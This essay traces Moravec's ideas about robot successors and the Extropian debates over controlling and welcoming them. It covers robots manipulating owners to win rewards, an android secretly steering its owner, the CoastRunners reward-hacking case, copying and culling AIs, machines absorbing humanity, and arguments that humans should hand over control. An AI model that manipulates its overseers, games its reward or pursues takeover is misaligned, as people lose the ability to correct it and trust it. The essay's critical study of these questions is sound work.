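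The competition is rougher in the chapter than in the essay, where minds mostly trade. An Ex may take a neighbor's space by force or threats, or offer it useful information subtly slanted to win it over to the giver's purposes. The conversion to cyberspace eventually spreads at nearly the speed of light, so it arrives with almost no warning. Earth's "somewhat backward" robot defenders are helpless because the wave converts the matter they are made of. They may continue as simulations, defending a simulated Earth and its simulated people. Moravec thinks the people are safer than before, because powerful minds now value them as memories. But their safety would depend entirely on those minds' continuing interest, and they would have no vote, property or defenders of their own.

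### Could people control the robots?

Even the temporary defense of Earth depends on robots that stay loyal. Moravec thought this was feasible because engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving, whereas enslaving a person takes force and constant vigilance against the person's inborn needs. Powerful modules would make a robot's plans, and much simpler conditioning modules would rate the results as good or bad. Moravec admitted that companies built this way might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, which people would then have to adjust. He also expected companies to study their customers so closely that they could steer them as adults steer toddlers.

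Steve Witham, who posted as FutureNerd, saw a danger in controlling robots through pleasure. As the Extropians Digest quotes him, he argued that if an owner presses a button to give a robot pleasure, then owner, button and robot become one system, and the owner is only a small part of it if the robot has nearly all the intelligence. The robot would learn how to get the button pressed. Moravec answered that he had no button in mind. The robot would feel good when a psychology module inside it judged that its owner was happy. Witham then asked who would train the module, and how anyone could give it a subtle enough idea of what an owner wants. Moravec's change doesn't remove the original problem either, since a robot could still influence the module's input, for instance by making its owner look happy.

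Edgar Swank agreed with Witham that an owner's happiness was a dangerous goal for a robot. In the Extropians Digest of August 1, he proposed compelling robots to follow orders instead, because an owner might cancel a bad order before it did permanent damage. The owner could also ask the robot whether it had been manipulating anyone. In Swank's example, an android confesses that it started "spontaneous" sex play to keep its owner from eating a second dessert. This method works only if the android has to tell the truth, and somebody would first have to verify that it did. Swank conceded that an uploaded human working as a slave would be under no such compulsion.

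Peter McCluskey thought that control depended on how people first achieved AI. If they designed it in the classical way, as a set of logical parts, he could imagine keeping it enslaved. But he expected them to succeed sooner by uploading, or with neural networks partly shaped by artificial evolution. He thought uploaded people would refuse to be slaves. In the networks, intelligence would come from rewarding independent thought throughout the system, which would conflict with rewarding servility. McCluskey could not think how anyone would verify that a conditioning system in such a network worked as intended. He worried most that harmful AI might arrive before he and his friends could upload.

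Swank suggested putting a logical program in charge, with neural networks below it to handle vision, speech and balance. The networks could communicate only through the program. But the program would get all its information about the world from the networks, and recognizing what a person wants is the kind of job Swank would have given to a network.

Whitmore had deeper doubts about reward. He found it quaint that anyone still believed in behaviorist methods of control, and cited W. F. Brewer's 1974 review of conditioning experiments. Brewer had concluded that rewards change even rats' picture of how their world works, rather than simply instilling habits. If Whitmore was right, a rewarded robot might only learn what brings rewards, without coming to love obedience. Krieger, a "more-or-less behaviorist", was surprised and promised to look up the references.

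A well-known later case supports the same conclusion. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by rewarding it, to teach a program the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. McCluskey had expected training to reward independence. Here it rewarded whatever raised the score, which is closer to Witham's slave with the button. But McCluskey was right that a trained network may not do what its owner intended. The researchers could see this mistake on the screen, but a network that behaved well in every test could still behave differently elsewhere, so his doubt about verification still applies.

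Perry Metzger had more confidence in brute methods. He and Witham discussed "copying and culling" AIs, presumably by keeping the copies that served well and deleting the others. Witham called this powerful and monstrous but doubted that it would work fast enough. Metzger replied that he expected humans or their successors to find a way if one existed. Witham agreed, but said they would have to find it after the first AI of human ability appeared and before AIs dominated the economy. He expected that period to be short, because suitable computers would already be common when the software was ready. He wrote that "it's all over" once somebody put a copy on a public file server.

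On Moravec's figures, the owners would have more time. He assumed that in each of the first three generations, the factory supercomputers would be a hundred times as powerful as the robots' own computers. If the first human-level program needed a whole supercomputer, a thief would have few places to run it, and ordinary machines would take about thirteen years to catch up at his assumed rate of progress. Witham's conclusion follows only if the software is developed after ordinary machines are powerful enough to run it.

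### The timetable in 2026

Hardware reached Moravec's estimate earlier than he predicted. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a video game graphics card released in 2017, could do more than ten trillion arithmetic operations a second, his figure for a human brain. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card does many simple operations in parallel, but it suggests that raw computing power was not what held robots back after that. Robots still lacked human ability, so either the estimate was too low or, as Witham expected, the software was late.

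By Moravec's timetable, robots in 2026 should be at the level of primates, able to model a room and imitate the people in it. Less capable robots should already have jobs everywhere, and robots that reason should be at least four years away. Reasoning is in fact far ahead of this schedule. The research organization METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks mostly involve software. In March 2025 METR put the figure for the best model at about one hour and found that the figure had been doubling about every seven months, more than three times as fast as the growth in computing power on which Moravec based his dates.

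Robot bodies have progressed more slowly. Moravec expected general-purpose robots to reach some households by 2010, the end of his first generation of robots. The robots common in homes today are vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, each built for a single job.

Reasoning advanced faster than robot bodies, and the order of Moravec's robot generations was wrong. But he had said that reasoning was the easier problem, and he expected reasoning programs on ordinary computers to be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. He was wrong to think that robotics would make the fastest progress on the rest. He believed that conventional AI had dealt with about a millionth of the problem, and that robots would have to acquire the abilities of animals one after another before they could use its results. He dismissed imitating nervous systems as very slow, partly because examining a working brain is so tedious.

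Krieger's prediction was more accurate on this point. He called himself a skeptic and expected no machine that was "interesting to talk to" until computers were as complex as the brain, but he thought these machines would be neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks, although they learned mainly from text and do not copy the brain's wiring. Moravec had also predicted that reasoning programs would sometimes take control of robot bodies, but only in the fourth generation, after robots had learned to see and move. Engineers are already trying this with language models.

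## Would replacement be welcome? The argument from the 1990s to 2026

Moravec told the Extropians in 1993 that clever engineering could protect biological people only for a while. He had been arguing since the 1980s that people should welcome the machines that would replace them. The Extropians were still debating such a handover years later.

### Why Moravec welcomed successors

One of his reasons was that the machines would be humanity's offspring because they would inherit its culture, as he had argued in *Mind Children*. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, added that culture is already by far the larger part of us, measured in information. By building robots that reason like people, humanity would produce "a worthy successor" or, depending on one's point of view, transform itself into something new. He expected the machines to share human goals because they would learn from people.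 But he also predicted in the same article that robot slaves will develop "a volition and purposes of their own". Descent might explain why people would feel attached to such machines, but it doesn't guarantee that the machines would care about what people care about.

Moravec's boldest reason was that nobody can avoid being replaced. He applied this even to immortals in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* (Moravec, 1988). An immortal that keeps changing to match its competitors loses a little of its original self each time, until none is left. What it becomes depends on which traits succeed in the universe, and Moravec thought many different starting points would lead to the same result. He concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with uploaded people.

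Because Moravec considered change inevitable, he recommended embracing it. People who did would be more likely to survive from day to day, make interesting discoveries sooner and be readier for competition, but they would lose their present selves faster. They might even trade pieces of memory and personality through a common pool. Dying would then mean dissolving into the pool, and could be reversed for a while.

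Extropians found this appealing. Bradbury (2000), in *Moravec article available*, told the list on May 2 that the article was now online and held little new for "list oldies". About two hours later, Hanson quoted the whole passage on immortality and wrote that he "especially liked" it. He didn't say why, but six years earlier he had predicted that competition would reshape the values of uploaded people.

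Moravec gave some more practical reasons in *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of him for *Wired*. He said that an ice age, an unstable sun, a disease or a comet would sooner or later overwhelm a species that stayed as it was. He denied that succession would be a demise, since a new generation of children does not make its parents extinct, and added that robots were much more likely than children to resurrect us. He also questioned the prospect of "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", because he thought people had already played out most of the interesting human stories.

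Moravec insisted that nobody would force this on the public. People would buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that said it was conscious. A fourth would explain to its owners why something they wanted to do was a mistake, "because it loves you". But he also told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is, and that those who disliked it would get used to it. Buying robots would be a weak form of consent, because buyers would not be agreeing to be replaced by the robots' successors. In Moravec's forecast, people who never bought a robot would lose the Earth along with those who did.

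### Does a shared ending make the paths equally good?

Suppose Moravec is right that both paths end in the same place. Let a(t) be how good year t is if the machines go on alone, and b(t) how good it is if uploaded people go with them. If the two histories become identical after year T, the second is better than the first by

[b(1) − a(1)] + [b(2) − a(2)] + … + [b(T) − a(T)].

Everything after year T cancels out, however long it lasts. If the second history contains a thousand good years for billions of people and the first has nothing comparable, those years still count in favor of the second. Moravec's conclusion follows only if nothing that happens before the two paths meet matters. By that standard, how anyone lives wouldn't matter either, since everyone dies. Moravec didn't hold to this standard himself, since the benefits he claimed for embracing change, such as earlier discoveries,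 all come before the paths meet.

Moravec came closest to accepting it in a 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, which Goertzel recounts. When Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots, Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and what mattered in the long run was what was left over. Dery objected to comparing failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society. "But I would," Moravec replied. Goertzel thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but still finds the answer hard to reconcile with More's benevolent superhuman. He regards this contradiction as the central weakness of Extropian thought and a main source of its energy.

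Other critics were harsher. According to Platt, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay that discussed Moravec's ideas. Platt doesn't give their reasoning, but he does report two of the critics' general complaints, that Moravec's vision has no place for art and culture and that robots would leave unemployed people without a purpose long before any transcendence happened. Moravec accepted that the second problem was real and said he saw no way to prevent it.

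Paul Fernhout made the most detailed objection. He spent nine months as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A researcher there told him forcefully that robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years, and that this was good. In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an essay written around 1992, Fernhout (2008) replied that intelligence is one way to survive among many, and that the universe doesn't push everything toward the same design. His example was the hydra, a brainless freshwater animal about five millimeters long, whose kind has survived for at least tens of millions of years. A larger brain might only make it harder for a hydra to reproduce.

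This weakens Moravec's claim that all paths converge. Fernhout also worried that machines might exterminate people and then go extinct themselves, leaving nobody to carry on the heritage. He used the comparison with children against replacement, arguing that parents can love a child without wishing to live any less, and that a species can produce a new one and outlast it.

Fernhout expected humans and machines to coexist, at worst with humans living like cockroaches in the machines' cities. His hydra example supports this less well, since hydras survive partly because people have little use for what hydras need, while the minds in "Pigs in Cyberspace" have a use for every atom. Fernhout conceded that humans and machines might compete more directly than machines and hydras.

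### Yudkowsky's welcome and his change of mind

In his list post *the robot scenario*, Max M (1996) described self-replicating robots that would conquer space as "offspring of the human race" while people gradually ceased to matter. He asked what reason biological beings would then have to go to space or live forever. Two years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further, wanting to bring about the Singularity, the creation of minds far beyond human intelligence, as soon as possible. List members called such minds Powers.

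In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself and everyone else. He argued that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, so it might not be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". A subscriber who posted as den Otter quoted the passage and objected that people could still steer the outcome, and that they should create the first superintelligence by gradually uploading and improving humans, without involving AIs.

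Yudkowsky's argument relied on there being correct answers to moral questions. In December 1998 Nick Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might recognize what is good without being motivated to do it, so its makers should build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. If programmers got the definition of "human" slightly wrong, an obedient machine might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted the machine to look for correct moral answers, because it could then correct its makers' mistakes, while fixed commands would magnify them. He thought it would be immoral to make sure that the machine was kind to humans, since the correct answers might not favor them.

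Bostrom (1998) replied that the makers could add safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic vote. People want to live, he wrote, and nobody should expect them to engineer their own martyrdom. He argued that even someone who did not share that wish should favor keeping a few inefficient humans, because supporting them would take little of the universe's resources and would insure against the possibility that human life has great moral value after all. Moravec's own storage figures support this argument. Yudkowsky's question about mistakes was harder to answer, and Bostrom admitted that a wrong definition could be disastrous.

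Yudkowsky also had a practical argument that didn't depend on machines being good. In March 1999 den Otter wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity "until he can transcend himself", because any other Power would have him at its mercy. Yudkowsky answered that if AI Powers turned out to be hostile, Powers that had once been human would almost certainly be hostile too. Only the first person to transcend would then be safe, which gave each person a one-in-six-billion chance, and everyone would try to sabotage everyone else. Meanwhile, he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Later that day, he called the Powers' treatment of humans "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but he thought this was still about ten times as likely to end well as all the alternatives combined.

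The practical argument, like Moravec's, assumes that a mind's starting point is unimportant. Moravec thought competition would reshape every mind in the same way, and Yudkowsky expected all sufficiently intelligent minds to behave the same way toward humans. If a Power's behavior instead depends on the goals it starts with, delay could be worthwhile because it would give people time to get those goals right.

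Yudkowsky came to believe this. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a proposal for building benevolent goals into a machine, and in essays from 2008 he described his earlier confidence that machines would automatically be moral as a mistake that could have killed everyone. His 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile" argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its minds inherit human values in detail. One of his examples is boredom. A mind with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat its best experience forever. The uploaded patient in Moravec's 1991 article reprograms himself to get bored more slowly so that he can work on long problems, and Moravec treats this as an ordinary upgrade. By 2025, when Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, he wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

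### Joining the machines

Many Extropians hoped to avoid the choice between resisting successors and making way for them. Peter McCluskey had wanted to upload before harmful AI arrived, and Minsky expected people to replace their brains entirely. An Extropian statement in Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman* looks forward to "finally merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". On this view, people would become humanity's successors themselves rather than be followed by separate ones.

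Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, disputed this in *Wired* in April 2000. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he discussed Moravec's book *Robot* and doubted that people downloaded into machines would still be themselves, or that robots would be our children in any sense. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Max More replied in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future" that this was unworkable, and also wrong because the same technologies could prevent disease and death. His reply answers Joy's proposal better than it answers Joy's doubts, since a cure for aging would be valuable even if uploading preserved nobody.

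In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson had already worked out what might happen if uploading succeeded. He assumes that engineers learn to copy a brain, piece by piece, before they understand it well enough to design an intelligent machine. An upload is then a skilled worker that anyone can duplicate for the cost of its hardware. Suppose that a new brain and body cost $100,000, that a lender charges 5% a year, and that an upload finds life worth living on $10,000 a year. A copy that earns more than $15,000 a year can pay the interest and still be glad to exist. If even one capable lawyer accepts this reasoning, she can keep copying herself until legal wages fall to about $15,000, even if the other lawyers reject it.

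Copying would also change what people value. Uploads that accepted low wages and valued life "even when life is hard" would multiply, while those that disliked being copied would become a shrinking minority. Later generations would lose most leisure that did not make them more productive, and they would treat losing a recent copy much as people now treat forgetting a drunken evening. Children would rarely be worth the investment, because an adult copy could start work at once.

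So uploading would not protect people from the process Moravec described, but it would change where the process started. Hanson thought selection could act on the ordinary variety of human values for a long time. In the meantime, he argued, almost everyone could benefit. Ordinary people would lose their wages but could grow richer if they owned shares in the upload economy. If voters objected, taxing uploads would be better than banning them. Delay could make the outcome less equal, because hardware would keep getting cheaper, and the first few dozen people to upload could then fill nearly every job with fast copies of themselves.

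Hanson also thought that uploads would be less likely to rebel if they lived among other people. He pointed out that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. He warned against banishing uploads to space, which was roughly Moravec's plan for people who became machines, or treating them as property, which was roughly his plan for robots.

James Hughes, a bioethicist and transhumanist on the political left, called the article a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. In a debate with Hughes two years later, Hanson protested that he had made a forecast and had not advocated most of what he described. He asked whom Hughes wanted to help. Uploads would be poorest per person, he argued, but the most-copied families would be large and successful, and the poorest of all might be the uploads that a population limit prevented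 from existing. Hughes wanted a basic income and regulation to slow the change, which he thought would otherwise be dangerous and undemocratic. Hanson replied that only very strict limits on copying could keep wages high. That may be true, but a forecast of what happens without limits doesn't show that the limits would be worse.

Bostrom argued for limits in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He described two ways competition could remove what makes minds valuable. Uploads might replace their mental functions one by one with more efficient programs until nobody was conscious, a process similar to the purchase of mental processes in "Pigs in Cyberspace". Or minds might stay conscious but give up play, humor, art and love. Bostrom suggested that some of these had evolved to show off good qualities, which minds would no longer need to do if they could inspect one another directly. The economy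 could keep growing through either change, so people could not rely on a fall in wealth to warn them.

His remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could set rules for everyone and prevent rivals from escaping them. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. It could reward beings for remaining the kind worth preserving, but it would have to exist before unregulated competitors spread beyond its reach. Most Extropians would have hated such an authority. Yudkowsky's old objection also applies, because if a singleton enforced the wrong idea of a valuable life, no one would have anywhere to escape to.

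### Successors and handovers in the 2020s

Moravec's conclusion still has defenders. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called succession inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people could choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Even if succession is inevitable, whether pride is justified depends on what the machines turn out to be like.

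Daniel Faggella, who writes about AI and organizes meetings on the subject, sets conditions for welcoming a successor. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer it to decide the future in their place. He particularly wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing. Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1991, though that alone doesn't show that Faggella got it from him. Faggella's conditions would rule out the unconscious economy that Bostrom feared, if somebody could test a machine for consciousness.

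Others hope to persuade the successors to keep us. Chakrabarti's *epistle to the successor* (2025) updates a 2023 letter by James Miller and colleagues that gives future AIs reasons to preserve humanity and the planet's ecosystem. The letter is meant to avoid reasons that only a human would accept, as Bostrom's moral insurance was in 1998.

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies quarreled over a narrower question, whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes little sense to insist on driving once the machine is demonstrably safer. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive,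 Dario Amodei, as saying that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

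Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quoted him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products differently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also covered his reply.

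This dispute is not about succession in Moravec's sense, because people can hand over decisions without dying out or becoming machines. But Amodei's remark about accepting worse decisions still bears directly on Moravec's argument, because it implies that self-government has value regardless of its results. It is hard to say where a task ends and government begins. Moravec's customers buy a better household robot each time, and the last one tells them what they ought to do, although they never voted to be governed by machines.
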